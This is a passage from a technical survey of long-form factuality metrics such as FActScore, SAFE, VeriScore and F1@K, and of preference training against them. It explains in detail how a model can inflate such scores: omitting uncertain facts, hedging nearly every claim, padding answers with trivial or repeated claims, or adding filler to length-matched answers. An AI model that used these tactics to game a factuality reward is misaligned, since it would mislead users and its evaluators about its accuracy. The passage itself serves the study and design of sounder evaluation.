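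The length of the preceding text made little difference either. Precision in a 200-word section on a person's career was 92.5% after about 100 words on their early life and 92.3% after about 400. Precision depended more on how much GPT-4o had to write about one topic. It was 86.0% when the model wrote 400 words on early life and 400 on career in separate answers, and 88.3% when each answer covered both topics in 200 words apiece. The total amount of text on each topic was the same in both cases. This fits the explanation that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably.

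These results come from one model that followed instructions about length. Across different models, length predicts precision poorly. *Beyond Precision* compared six models on prompts from many fields, and GPT-4o-mini had the highest precision although it made more claims than three of the others. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which wrote by far the longest answers, clearly lost precision by covering more. A developer training a single model is in the situation Zhao and colleagues studied, where a model writes shorter or longer answers from the same knowledge.

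### What a checker does with "may have"

A model that is unsure of a detail can also keep it and add a hedge. The effect on precision depends on how the checker handles hedged statements. Suppose the model hedges its two least certain claims, which have chances of 0.30 and 0.20 of being supported.

| Treatment of hedged claims | Expected precision | What raises the score most |
|---|---|---|
| Check them as if the model had asserted them | 0.678 | Deleting them |
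| Drop them from the list | 0.785 | Hedging everything except the surest claim |
| Keep the "may" and accept the weaker statement | 0.828 | Hedging everything |

If the checker ignores hedges, adding them doesn't raise the score, and since raters tend to dislike hedges, training on both signals encourages a model to leave them out. If the checker drops hedged claims, hedging a claim affects the score exactly as deleting it would. By the proof above, the highest-scoring answer then contains one firm claim and nine hedged ones, and scores 0.98. This is better for the reader than deletion because it keeps the information. But eight of the claims are at least as likely to be right as wrong, and with nine of the ten hedged, the reader can no longer tell the strong claims from the weak ones. If the checker accepts weakened statements as supported, the problem is worse still, because almost any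 claim "may" be true.

Real checkers differ in what they extract. FActScore breaks down everything in the text. When PerplexityAI stated in one answer that little information was available about the Romanian writer Zamfir Arbore, Min and colleagues' annotators labelled this admission as an unsupported claim, which lowered the score. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) leaves out material that nobody could verify, such as advice, fiction and subjective opinion. A hedged date of birth does not clearly belong to any of these categories.

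The number of claims varies considerably with the choice of extractor. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) applied four extractors to the same texts. After filtering, VeriScore's method produced 7,158 claims, while the method from SAFE, a 2024 checker that uses Google Search, produced 15,020. Many of the extra claims have nothing to do with hedging, but the gap shows how much of an answer an extractor can leave out of T before any checking begins.

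*UNCLE* (2025), a benchmark for expressions of uncertainty, notes that the standard studies of long answers did not check whether the answers expressed uncertainty or whether they did so accurately. *LoGU* (2024) addresses this by scoring hedges separately. It turns a hedged detail into a short question for the model and counts the hedge as justified if the model answers incorrectly. A model that hedges everything would do badly on this test because it would answer many of the questions correctly. *LoGU* also reports the number of incorrect claims, which a model can't lower by adding easy claims.

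### "Biden is a human"

The proof treats the list of ten claims as fixed, but a model can also add claims that are nearly certain. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden that says ten times that he is human would have perfect precision and also escape the length penalty. Min's software removes a claim that exactly repeats another from the same sentence, but it does not compare claims across sentences.

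Jiang and colleagues wrote sample biographies of five people in two styles, one full of trivial statements and the other full of repeated ones. They used these samples to generate many more, then trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to imitate each style. They scored the models' output using FActScore with and without Core, their filter for trivial and repeated claims.

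| Model and style | FActScore | With Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 outscored the normal version of Mistral by 28 points with answers that contained almost no information. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to generate at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it. These models learned by copying examples, so the experiment shows that empty answers score highly and are easy to learn, but not that a model rewarded for precision would start producing them without examples.

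In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and then added sentences in the trivial or repetitive style. With enough of these sentences, the corrupted biographies had a higher FActScore than the originals, but they never scored higher when Core was used.

Core filters claims after they are extracted and before they are checked. It starts with a list of statements that are true of almost anyone in a biography, such as that the person exists or breathes. A second language model estimates the probability of each extracted claim given those statements, and the claim's weight is the negative logarithm of that probability. A claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of 3.0. Core then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another,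 and discards any that follow from the initial list. Precision is the fraction of the remaining claims that are supported.

For example, one sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins yields the claims that he was a pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he held this post on Apollo 11, and that he did so in 1969. The last claim implies the other three, so Core keeps only that one. Without such a filter, the extractor can inflate the score. Song and colleagues' annotators noticed that SAFE turned a statement about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, the first being that it is a place.

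The filter depends on language models to judge implication and probability, and Jiang and colleagues accept that it will not stop every way of inflating the score. It also doesn't stop a model from raising its precision by saying less. If the ten claims in the earlier example were all distinct and informative, Core would keep them all, and stating only the surest would still give the highest precision.

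### A fair measure of answers of equal length

Much of this matters less when FActScore is used as Min and colleagues designed it, to measure how accurate existing models are. If two answers have the same number of claims, the one with higher precision has more correct claims, so precision is a sound way to compare them, provided that the claims are distinct and relevant. The three commercial systems in the human study gave answers of different lengths, but the more precise systems also made more claims, so brevity can't explain their ranking.

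The defence is weaker for the later comparison of twelve models, in which Vicuna's biographies had nearly three times as many claims as Alpaca's. Readers could allow for this because Min and colleagues printed the number of claims and the share of prompts answered for every model. A training algorithm that receives only the precision of each answer cannot correct for these differences. It also changes the model's behaviour in response to the score, so the number of claims no longer stays where ordinary training left it. Jiang and colleagues raised this concern about work that was already optimising models against FActScore, and asked whether the reported gains came from better factual accuracy or a weakness in the measure.

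## Training on rankings by precision, 2023 to 2024

The kind of training that worried Jiang and colleagues began within months of FActScore's release. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) ranked sampled answers by precision, then trained on the rankings with DPO. They used the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, open models from Meta.

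### From sampled answers to pairs

The training prompts requested short biographies of 296 well-known people and asked 900 questions about 150 medical conditions, such as what the symptoms of a stroke are. Tian and colleagues sampled ten answers to each biography prompt and six to each medical question, and gave every answer a truth score. They paired each answer with every other answer to the same prompt and labelled the one with the higher score as better. Ten answers give 45 pairs and six give 15, so the biography set could hold up to 13,320 pairs and the medical set up to 13,500, minus ties. Before DPO, the model was trained to imitate all the sampled answers, good and bad, through supervised fine-tuning.

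The researchers tried two truth scores. The first is precision, checked against Wikipedia as in FActScore. For the second, which needs no outside evidence, GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama 1 answers it 20 times. If 18 of the 20 answers are "the cello", the claim scores 0.9, and the full response's score is the average over its claims. This works to the extent that a model is more consistent on questions it gets right. But the method never compares the claim with the most common answer, so a biography that called Ma a flutist would also get 0.9 for that claim. The score measures how consistently the model answers a question about the claim's subject, rather than directly measuring whether the claim is true.

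### Correct and incorrect facts after training

The table shows the average number of facts per answer for 59 people and 50 medical conditions that were not in the training data.

| Model and training | Biographies: correct | Biographies: wrong | Medical: correct | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, before DPO | 13.8 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| Llama 1, ranked by Wikipedia check | 14.8 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
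| Llama 1, ranked by confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama 2, before DPO | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama 2, ranked by Wikipedia check | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama 2, ranked by confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

With the Wikipedia check, the number of correct facts rose in all four comparisons, so omission can't explain the higher precision. Llama 1's biographies shrank from 26 facts to 19, but only because they contained fewer errors. With ranking by confidence, Llama 1's biographies lost 3.2 correct facts along with 9.2 wrong ones. Cutting them to the same length at random would have left about 7 correct facts rather than 10.6, so the training selectively removed errors, but part of its gain came from saying less.

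The model did not write one-line biographies, although that would have maximised precision. This may be because DPO learns only from the pairs it is given. All the sampled answers were short paragraphs, so the pairs probably included few very short answers that could be preferred.

The same kind of checker produced both the training labels and the results, so Tian and colleagues also hired people to check Llama 1's answers against Wikipedia. By the human count, accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions, so the improvement was real. It was smaller for Llama 2's chat version, which Meta had already trained on human preferences. Training that model on the Wikipedia-based ranking cut wrong facts per biography from 6.4 to 4.1 and raised correct ones from 19.0 to 19.9, but barely changed the medical answers.

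Counts of facts don't show which facts a model has dropped. Before DPO, Llama 1's sample biography of the filmmaker Greta Gerwig mentioned that she directed *Lady Bird*. After training with the Wikipedia check, the model left this out and falsely stated that she was nominated for an Oscar for acting in the film. The trained models also wrote in a plainer style, and GPT-4 rated Llama 1's answers as less conversational than before in 31 of 40 comparisons. Nobody measured whether readers preferred the new answers.

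The rise in correct facts may also depend on training and testing on the same kind of prompt. In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with the method on questions about many topics, then tested it on biographies. Wrong facts per biography fell from 31.6 to 24.0, and correct facts fell from 16.8 to 15.9.

### Preference training adds facts and errors

General-purpose chatbots also have to write stories and give advice, and developers usually train them for all these tasks with a preference reward. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, studied how this training affects factuality. (The first author is Sheng-Chieh Lin, not the Lin of *TruthfulQA*.) They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 prompts with human-written answers. The model then wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 further prompts and graded them itself from 1 to 5 on qualities such as relevance,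 coverage and clarity. For each prompt, the answers with the highest and lowest grades formed a DPO pair.

A GPT-4 judge preferred the resulting model to its predecessor 72.9% of the time on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions. The new model's biographies were 22% longer and contained 24.6 correct facts, up from 21.1, and 35.0 wrong ones, up from 26.8. Only 30% of the added facts were correct, so precision fell from 44.7% to 42.3%.

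The effect was less clear on two other sets of factual prompts. Precision rose from 38.6% to 41.6% on one and fell from 54.4% to 52.9% on the other, FAVA, where answers gained about seven correct facts for each additional error. On all three sets, preference training led to answers with more errors but also considerably more correct information.

Lin and colleagues tested whether showing the model better answers would fix this, using biographies that the smaller Llama 2 7B had written with the help of retrieved Wikipedia passages. When they used DPO to train the model to prefer these to its unaided biographies, precision fell from 35.7% to 23.5%. When they instead ranked the unaided biographies by FActScore, as Tian and colleagues had done, precision rose from 37.9% to 41.6%. Their explanation for the drop is that the retrieved facts were often new to the model, so it learned to state details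 of that kind without learning the details themselves.

### Sorting prompts by kind

FLAME therefore treats fact-seeking prompts differently from the rest. The model sorts the prompts by judging whether a reply needs factual knowledge from Wikipedia. It classed "Please give me a brief history of coffee" as fact-seeking, but not a request for a story about a pig on the moon. The sorting is rough, since the model also classed a request to solve a cubic equation as fact-seeking. Of the 3,200 original prompts, 1,013 were classed as fact-seeking.

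During supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates its own earlier answers to fact-seeking prompts and human answers to all other prompts. For DPO, every prompt can supply a preference pair, as before. Fact-seeking prompts can also supply a precision pair, the most and least precise of the four answers. Lin and colleagues discarded a precision pair if the two answers' preference grades differed by more than half a point. This left 18,603 preference pairs and 4,211 precision pairs.

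The table gives the published results, with facts counted per biography. The win rates are for AlpacaEval, against the model in the second row.

| Training of Llama 2 70B | Precision | Correct | Wrong | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written examples | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| … then preference pairs | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| … then precision pairs | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
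| … then both | 44.9% | 23.7 | 30.3 | 51.7% |
| Own answers to fact-seeking prompts, human answers to others | 49.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 | 29.1% |
| … then preference pairs | 46.3% | 24.0 | 28.7 | 50.4% |
| … then both (FLAME) | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

FLAME's biographies had 1.3 more correct facts and 6.5 fewer wrong ones than those from ordinary preference training, and the judge rated the two methods' answers to general instructions about equally. Amatya and colleagues later confirmed the factual gain but measured a win rate of only 37.7%.

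Adding the precision pairs accounted for only 1.6 of the 5.6 points of added precision, almost entirely through extra correct facts. The other 4.0 points came from changing the examples in supervised fine-tuning. The ranking was also noisy. Lin and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.34 between their checker's error counts and those of human annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Sorting the prompts mainly protected helpfulness. When the researchers started from the model trained on human-written examples and built precision pairs from all prompts, precision in biographies was about two points higher than with sorting. But the number of correct facts fell from 23.7 to 21.7, and the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%.

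### Conflicts within a single answer

Sorting works well for the request about the pig on the moon, where precision hardly matters, but it doesn't help much with a request for a biography, because a good biography has to be both accurate and detailed.

Take the Moynahan biography, with six of nine claims supported, and the single correct statement that she is an actress. Suppose the model grades them 4 and 2. The biography wins on preference and the one-liner on precision, but the gap in grades is above half a point, so FLAME drops the precision pair and only the preference counts. Now suppose the grades are 3.2 and 3.0. The same two answers can then enter the training data twice with opposite labels. If z is the expression inside σ in the DPO formula for one order of the answers, the combined loss is

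−log σ(z) − log σ(−z),

which is smallest at z = 0. At that point, the odds between the two answers are the same as before training, so the two signals have cancelled out. In neither case does the model learn to keep the biography's six supported claims and drop the other three.

Lin and colleagues also tried ranking answers by the preference grade plus five times the precision. A difference of one third in precision then offsets 1.67 points in the grade, so the biography beats the one-liner if its grade is at least 1.67 points higher. This makes the trade-off between precision and grade explicit, but the results were about the same as with separate pairs, and the method still ranks whole answers.

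When DPO trains on rankings of whole answers, it also reinforces false sentences in the better answer and discourages true ones in the worse answer, because an answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences. Mask-DPO, by Gu and colleagues, leaves these sentences out of the sum, so the model learns only from true sentences in the better answer and false ones in the worse answer.

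On questions like those in its training data, Mask-DPO raised the share of correct sentences from 68% with ordinary DPO to 78%. However, the model that judged the sentences had also supplied the training labels, and the rise measured by FActScore was much smaller, from 23.4% to 25.6%. On biographies, Mask-DPO was only slightly more precise than Tian and colleagues' method (39.4% against 38.0%), and it produced 12.2 correct facts per biography, compared with 15.9 for that method and 16.8 for the untrained model. Labels for individual sentences can help DPO target false statements, but they don't prevent it from shortening answers.

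### Pairs of similar length

DPO raises the probability of whatever distinguishes the better answers from the worse ones, and length is an easy difference to learn. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) studied two collections of human preferences in which the chosen answers were on average only 5% and 8% longer than the rejected ones. Models trained on these collections with DPO nevertheless wrote answers about twice as long. Park and colleagues corrected this by adding a length term to the loss, which gives more weight to pairs in which the shorter answer won.

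Training on rankings by precision can make a model say less, because the more factual answer is often the one that leaves something out. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) gives an idea of how much shorter answers can raise precision. It fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the model's own biographies, each cut to a limited number of claims that the model's internal activations suggested were true. Precision rose from 29.6% to 76.6%, but the average biography shrank from 63 claims to 10.5, and the model refused 29% of requests. Keeping claims at random instead still raised precision to 53.4%, so about half of the gain came from shorter answers and refusals rather than from picking out true claims.

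Chen and colleagues dealt with this by pairing answers of similar length. They sampled ten answers to each of about 4,000 factual questions and considered only pairs in which the better answer's precision was more than 0.1 higher and its length was within 10% of the worse answer's. For each question, they kept the qualifying pair with the largest difference in precision, and they dropped questions with no qualifying pair. This left about 3,700 pairs.

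Besides stopping the model from learning brevity, these limits ensure that the better answer in every pair has more supported claims, provided the number of claims is proportional to length. Let the worse answer have T claims and precision P, and so PT supported claims. The better answer has at least 0.9T claims and a precision above P + 0.1, so it has more than 0.9(P + 0.1)T supported claims. This is at least PT whenever P is 0.9 or less, and P must be below 0.9 because the better answer's precision is more than 0.1 higher and cannot exceed 1.

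The more precise answer isn't always shorter, though. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025), which ranks answers by how consistent their claims are across samples, reports that the preferred answers were generally shorter for the model Phi-3 but longer for Llama 3. Adjusting the pairs for length led to more claims per answer but lower precision. Length limits are also used in general preference training. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, excludes pairs in which one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

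### Length-matched training on Llama-3.1-8B

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason step by step before answering. They first used supervised fine-tuning on the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question, with no limit on length, and then used DPO on their length-matched pairs. The table shows precision and supported claims for the original model, after fine-tuning, and after DPO. It also shows each trained version's win rate against the original model.

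| Benchmark | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0 → 75.1 → 79.7 | 36.8 → 26.2 → 32.4 | 55.7 → 47.2 |
| FAVA | 48.3 → 62.1 → 70.5 | 30.7 → 18.5 → 26.6 | 49.0 → 33.7 |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2 → 70.1 → 79.2 | 30.7 → 22.9 → 33.9 | 43.1 → 32.5 |
| Biography | 25.9 → 36.5 → 46.6 | 10.3 → 8.9 → 12.1 | 56.5 → 48.3 |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2 → 26.6 → 50.9 | 7.8 → 7.1 → 16.4 | 54.9 → 30.1 |
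| FactBench-Hard | 53.3 → 65.1 → 79.7 | 28.3 → 21.3 → 33.0 | 47.0 → 35.0 |
| Average | 45.0 → 55.9 → 67.8 | 23.5 → 17.5 → 25.7 | 51.0 → 37.8 |

Fine-tuning on the most precise answers raised precision by 10.9 points but reduced the number of supported claims by a quarter. DPO on length-matched pairs raised precision by another 11.9 points and brought the number of supported claims to slightly above its original level. This is the expected effect of the length limits, but Chen and colleagues did not run DPO without them, so how much the limits contributed is unknown.

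The judge, GPT-4o, nevertheless preferred the original model's answers to the DPO model's in most comparisons. The fine-tuned model gave far fewer supported claims and still won about half the time, so a lack of correct detail can't explain this preference. The win rate tended to fall most where DPO added the most detail. It dropped by 25 points on Factory-Hard, where supported claims more than doubled, and by about 8 points on LongFact and Biography, where supported claims rose least in proportion.

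This pattern would make sense if many of the added claims were filler. When two answers are equally long, one that replaces a risky but useful sentence with a safe, irrelevant one has higher precision and is ranked higher. The judge may also have overrated the original model's invented details, as it perhaps did with QwQ. Filler seems more likely, because Chen and colleagues reached almost the same precision with a win rate above 50% when they trained the model online and also rewarded relevance.

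## Scores that also credit coverage, 2024 to 2026

Pairing answers of similar length keeps a model from learning to give short answers, but an answer with only the surest claim still scores higher on precision than any fuller answer. Since 2024, several research groups have used scores that also credit an answer for covering enough facts, which requires some way to decide how much coverage is enough.

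### LongFact and SAFE

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced a question set called LongFact, a checker and the score F1@K in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. LongFact has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, including medicine, sports and philosophy. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, each of which is about a specific object or concept and takes several paragraphs to answer well. The standard procedure also includes asking the model for as many details and examples as possible. In *FactAlign*, Huang and Chen (2024) counted 109 claims per answer when GPT-4 Turbo responded to LongFact prompts, compared with 50 in its biographies.

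The checker, SAFE, splits an answer into claims with the same instructions as FActScore. It then rewrites each claim to stand alone, for example by replacing "his" with a name, because it checks claims through web searches rather than against one known Wikipedia article. Next, a language model sets aside claims that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, the model writes a Google query, reads the results, searches again if necessary, and decides whether the claim is supported.

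The relevance step is meant to exclude filler claims, but it worked badly when Song and colleagues tried it on five texts. It removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. In an answer about beautifully decorated castles, it dropped the construction dates of Castello Maniace, the answer's own example. The other removals were tautologies or not really claims, so the step caught no genuine filler. The texts probably contained little filler, since no one had trained a model to raise its score by adding it.

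Song and colleagues left the step out of their checker, VeriScore, partly because it was slow and expensive. Omitting it is reasonable when testing ordinary models but riskier when the checker supplies a reward, as the reply about Leon Wildes and immigration law showed.

### When F1@K stops rewarding another claim

With K as the number of expected facts, F1@K estimates recall as R = min(S/K, 1) and takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

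F1@K = 2PR/(P + R),

or zero if no claim is supported. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so perfect precision can't make up for very low recall. As long as S is no greater than K, substituting P = S/T and R = S/K gives a simpler form:

F1@K = 2S/(T + K).

The table applies the score to the earlier example of ten claims, whose chances of being right fall from 0.98 to 0.20. It uses the expected number of correct claims in place of S.

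| Claims stated | Expected correct | Precision | F1@5 | F1@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.980 | 0.327 | 0.218 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 0.943 | 0.708 | 0.515 |
| 5 | 4.48 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.689 |
| 6 | 5.18 | 0.863 | **0.927** | 0.740 |
| 7 | 5.78 | 0.826 | 0.905 | 0.771 |
| 8 | 6.28 | 0.785 | 0.880 | **0.785** |
| 9 | 6.58 | 0.731 | 0.845 | 0.774 |
| 10 | 6.78 | 0.678 | 0.808 | 0.753 |

The best answer has six claims when K is 5 and eight when K is 8. If the claims are right or wrong independently of one another, averaging the score over all possible outcomes gives the same best lengths.

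To see where the score stops rewarding additions, suppose S is below K and the model could add a claim with chance q of being right. The score rises if

2(S + q)/(T + 1 + K) > 2S/(T + K).

This simplifies to q > S/(T + K), which is half the current F1@K. With K = 8, the eight-claim answer scores 0.785, so a ninth claim would need a chance above 0.39 of being correct, but its chance is 0.30. With K = 5, the five-claim answer scores 0.896, and the sixth claim's chance of 0.70 is well above the threshold of 0.45. Adding it also takes the expected number of correct claims past 5, where recall reaches its cap. After that, a new claim can raise the score only by raising precision, so the seventh claim doesn't help, because its chance of 0.60 is below the first six claims' average of 0.86.

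Since F1@K can't exceed 1, the bar for adding a claim is never above 0.5 while S is below K, so any claim that is more likely right than wrong is worth stating. The bar is often far lower. With K = 100, a model that knew only these ten claims would do best to state all of them, and would also gain from adding guesses with a 7% chance of being right. Once S has passed K, the old rule applies again, and every claim less certain than the average lowers the score. K therefore largely determines what length scores best, and a high K rewards guessing by a model that knows little.

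The choice of K can change which model scores higher, as it does for two models that Huang and Chen tested on LongFact. GPT-3.5 Turbo made 52 claims per answer with a precision of 89%, and the open model OLMo-7B-Instruct made 132 with a precision of 67%. Multiplying the averages gives about 47 correct and 6 wrong claims for GPT-3.5 Turbo, against 88 correct and 44 wrong for OLMo. OLMo scores higher on F1@100, 75.4 to 61.6. With K = 50, the same averages would give GPT-3.5 Turbo about 91 and OLMo about 80. Neither ranking is wrong, because the right K depends on the request. A K of 100 suits a prompt that asks for as many details as possible, but seems much too high for an ordinary request.

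A similar score for short questions avoids the problem because the number of questions is known. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on those it attempted. If a model attempts A of N questions and gets C right, this equals 2C/(A + N), so N takes the place of K and the same rule applies. On questions that models had to answer from memory, OpenAI's o3 got 57.0% right and declined 1.9%, while GPT-5 got 55.7% right and declined 13.3%. GPT-5's combined score was higher, at 59.7 against 57.6. A model with GPT-5's score would still gain from guessing whenever its chance of being right was above about 30%.

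### VeriScore and the median answer

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as descriptions of a single event or state, with identifying details such as time and place. The extractor reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can fill in names without SAFE's rewriting step. Three annotators compared the two methods' lists of claims and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgments. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query, and a language model checks the claim against up to ten results.

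Song and colleagues set K separately for each set of prompts, as the median number of claims in the answers from all the models they tested. This gave 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies, 21 for each of two sets of Reddit questions, 11 for prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT, and 4 for a set of short factual questions. With K = 26, the Moynahan biography, with six of nine claims supported, scores 0.34 and the statement that she is an actress scores 0.07, whereas precision ranked the statement above the biography.

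The median adjusts K to the kind of prompt, but it measures how much models usually write, which may not be how much a reader needs. If the models in the comparison become wordier, K rises and an unchanged answer scores lower. Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favors longer outputs and that longer isn't always better. In their tests, one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 56.0 across six sets of prompts and a later version averaged 43.5. They attribute the gap to the later version's shorter answers, which were about 9 sentences long, compared with about 16 for the earlier version.

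K also doesn't match recall, because K includes unsupported claims and recall counts only supported ones. An answer with K claims gets a score equal to its precision, so an answer of typical length reaches full recall only if all its claims are supported. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) instead sets K to the median number of supported claims, which is an easier target. Both papers call the result VeriScore, but their scores aren't comparable.

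Chen and colleagues report S instead, partly because they consider K "semi-arbitrary" and doubt that a median reflects how many claims a question calls for. They also object that recall can exceed 1, but the formula that Song and colleagues published caps it at 1. The cap hides differences in detail, because with K = 32, answers with 32 and 43 supported claims both get full recall on LongFact.

One weakness of S is that it counts only claims that a search can confirm. Annotators for Song and colleagues checked 320 claims against search results and found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. The researchers then investigated 15 of the inconclusive claims by reading whole pages and searching further, which confirmed one and turned up weak evidence against another. Rewarding a model for S would therefore favor encyclopedic facts that are easy to find by search over explanations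 of causes, which are harder to confirm.

### Which facts matter

F1@K gives the same credit for Mary I's accession as for a remark about her musical tastes. *Beyond Precision* replaces the number K with a list of reference facts. It retrieves documents about the question, uses a language model to extract facts from them, and merges near-duplicates. A judge model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the subject. A fact's importance is the sum of its two ratings, each rescaled to between 0 and 1 and multiplied by an adjustable weight. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total for the whole list.

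Suppose the list for Mary I has three facts. Her accession in 1553 gets ratings of 5 and 5, her return to the line of succession gets 4 and 4, and her playing of the virginals gets 2 and 1. If the two ratings are weighted equally, the facts have importance 2, 1.5 and 0.25. An answer that covers her accession and the virginals has a plain recall of 67% and a weighted recall of 60%. An answer that covers her accession and her return to the line of succession has the same plain recall, but a weighted recall of 93%.

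The main published results give every fact equal weight. Each cell shows precision and then recall, in percent.

| Model | Biographies | LongFact | LongForm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 / 5.0 | 35.9 / 30.3 | 22.7 / 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0 / 9.9 | 34.4 / 31.8 | 27.7 / 8.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.3 / 3.0 | 36.5 / 34.7 | 20.1 / 4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9 / 4.8 | 35.5 / 37.9 | 20.7 / 6.2 |
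| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3 / 9.1 | 38.6 / 42.6 | 33.4 / 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1 / 10.9 | 28.6 / 44.4 | 24.5 / 8.3 |

*Beyond Precision* concludes that models are generally much better at precision than at recall. This was true for biographies and for LongForm, a mixed set of prompts based on web pages, but three of the six models had higher recall than precision on LongFact. The study also varied how many of the top-ranked facts counted and found that models covered a few highly important facts more reliably than the full list.

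*Beyond Precision* checks claims only against the documents it retrieved for the question, so a true claim that those documents don't mention counts as unsupported, and its low precision scores aren't rates of truth. Llama 3.1 8B has a biography precision of 8.0% here and 25.9% in Chen and colleagues' tests, where VeriScore searched the web separately for every claim. Low recall can also mislead, because the reference lists averaged only 7 to 11 facts. The instructions for extracting those facts asked for new or unusual ones and warned against general statements, so an ordinary biography could easily miss most of a list and still tell the reader what they wanted to know.

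Wanner and colleagues also rate the importance of the answer's own claims. GPT-4o labels each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, regardless of whether it is true. Their VITAL scores use only the vital claims. For recall, GPT-4o compiles a separate list of reference facts, some of them vital, from source documents. The table shows results for questions with a single answer, such as the one about Geronimo's tribe, before and after the researchers removed or falsified the key information.

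| Measure | Original answer | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision of vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Recall of all reference facts | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Recall of vital reference facts | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

Measuring precision on vital claims alone makes a false answer much easier to detect, but it still doesn't detect a missing one. An answer that never names the Apache makes no vital claim about the tribe that could be wrong. If vital precision were the reward, a model could raise its score by leaving out the fact the user asked for when it was unsure of that fact. Only the recall scores fall clearly when the key fact is missing, and they depend on a reference list.

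The method also works less well for open-ended requests. Falsifying the key fact in those answers lowered vital precision by 7 points and FActScore by 5. GPT-4o had labelled 11 of the average answer's 29 claims as vital, compared with 4 of 22 for single-answer questions, so one false claim lowered vital precision less. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether a person's birthplace matters more in a biography than their occupation.

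Both designs use a language model to judge importance. Wanner and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the answers, choose which fact to remove or falsify, label the claims and check them, so the labels may fit the test better than they fit a human reader's priorities. They leave open where numerical weights should come from, but suggest that the weights would have to reflect users' preferences and might differ by topic. The source of the weights matters more for a reward than for a test, because a model trained on them would learn to write what the labelling model marks as important.

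### A pass mark for addressing the request

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind benchmark that gives a model a document and a request and tells it to use only the document. The benchmark has 1,719 such tasks, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Three judge models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each check whether the document supports every claim in the answer, which requires neither K nor a list of facts. An answer with even one unsupported claim counts as inaccurate.

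A vague answer passes this test easily. For example, a model asked for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter could reply that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The judges therefore also decide whether each answer sufficiently addresses the request. If all three find that it doesn't, the benchmark counts the answer as inaccurate, even if it is true.

This gate lowered the nine tested models' average scores by between 0.4 and 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8% to 82.9% and lost first place to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fell from 85.6% to 83.6%. The drops could be small because the models rarely gave evasive answers, but the gate also seems to miss most such answers. In a test on 450 answers with known labels, the three judges appear to have missed 63%, 74% and 81% of the ineligible ones. Since all three must agree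 to reject an answer, the gate would have caught at most 19% of the ineligible answers in that test. Jacovi and colleagues don't specify which kind of answer these error rates refer to, but if they referred to acceptable answers, the judges would have rejected most of those, which is hard to reconcile with such small drops.

One likely reason is that the judges are given the request and the answer but not the document, so they can detect an empty answer but can't tell which important points an answer left out. When Jacovi and colleagues gave them the document too, agreement with the known labels got worse. The researchers chose the unanimity rule to remove only the worst answers and keep the benchmark focused on accuracy. The second version of the benchmark, part of *The FACTS Leaderboard*, keeps the same tasks and updates the judges.

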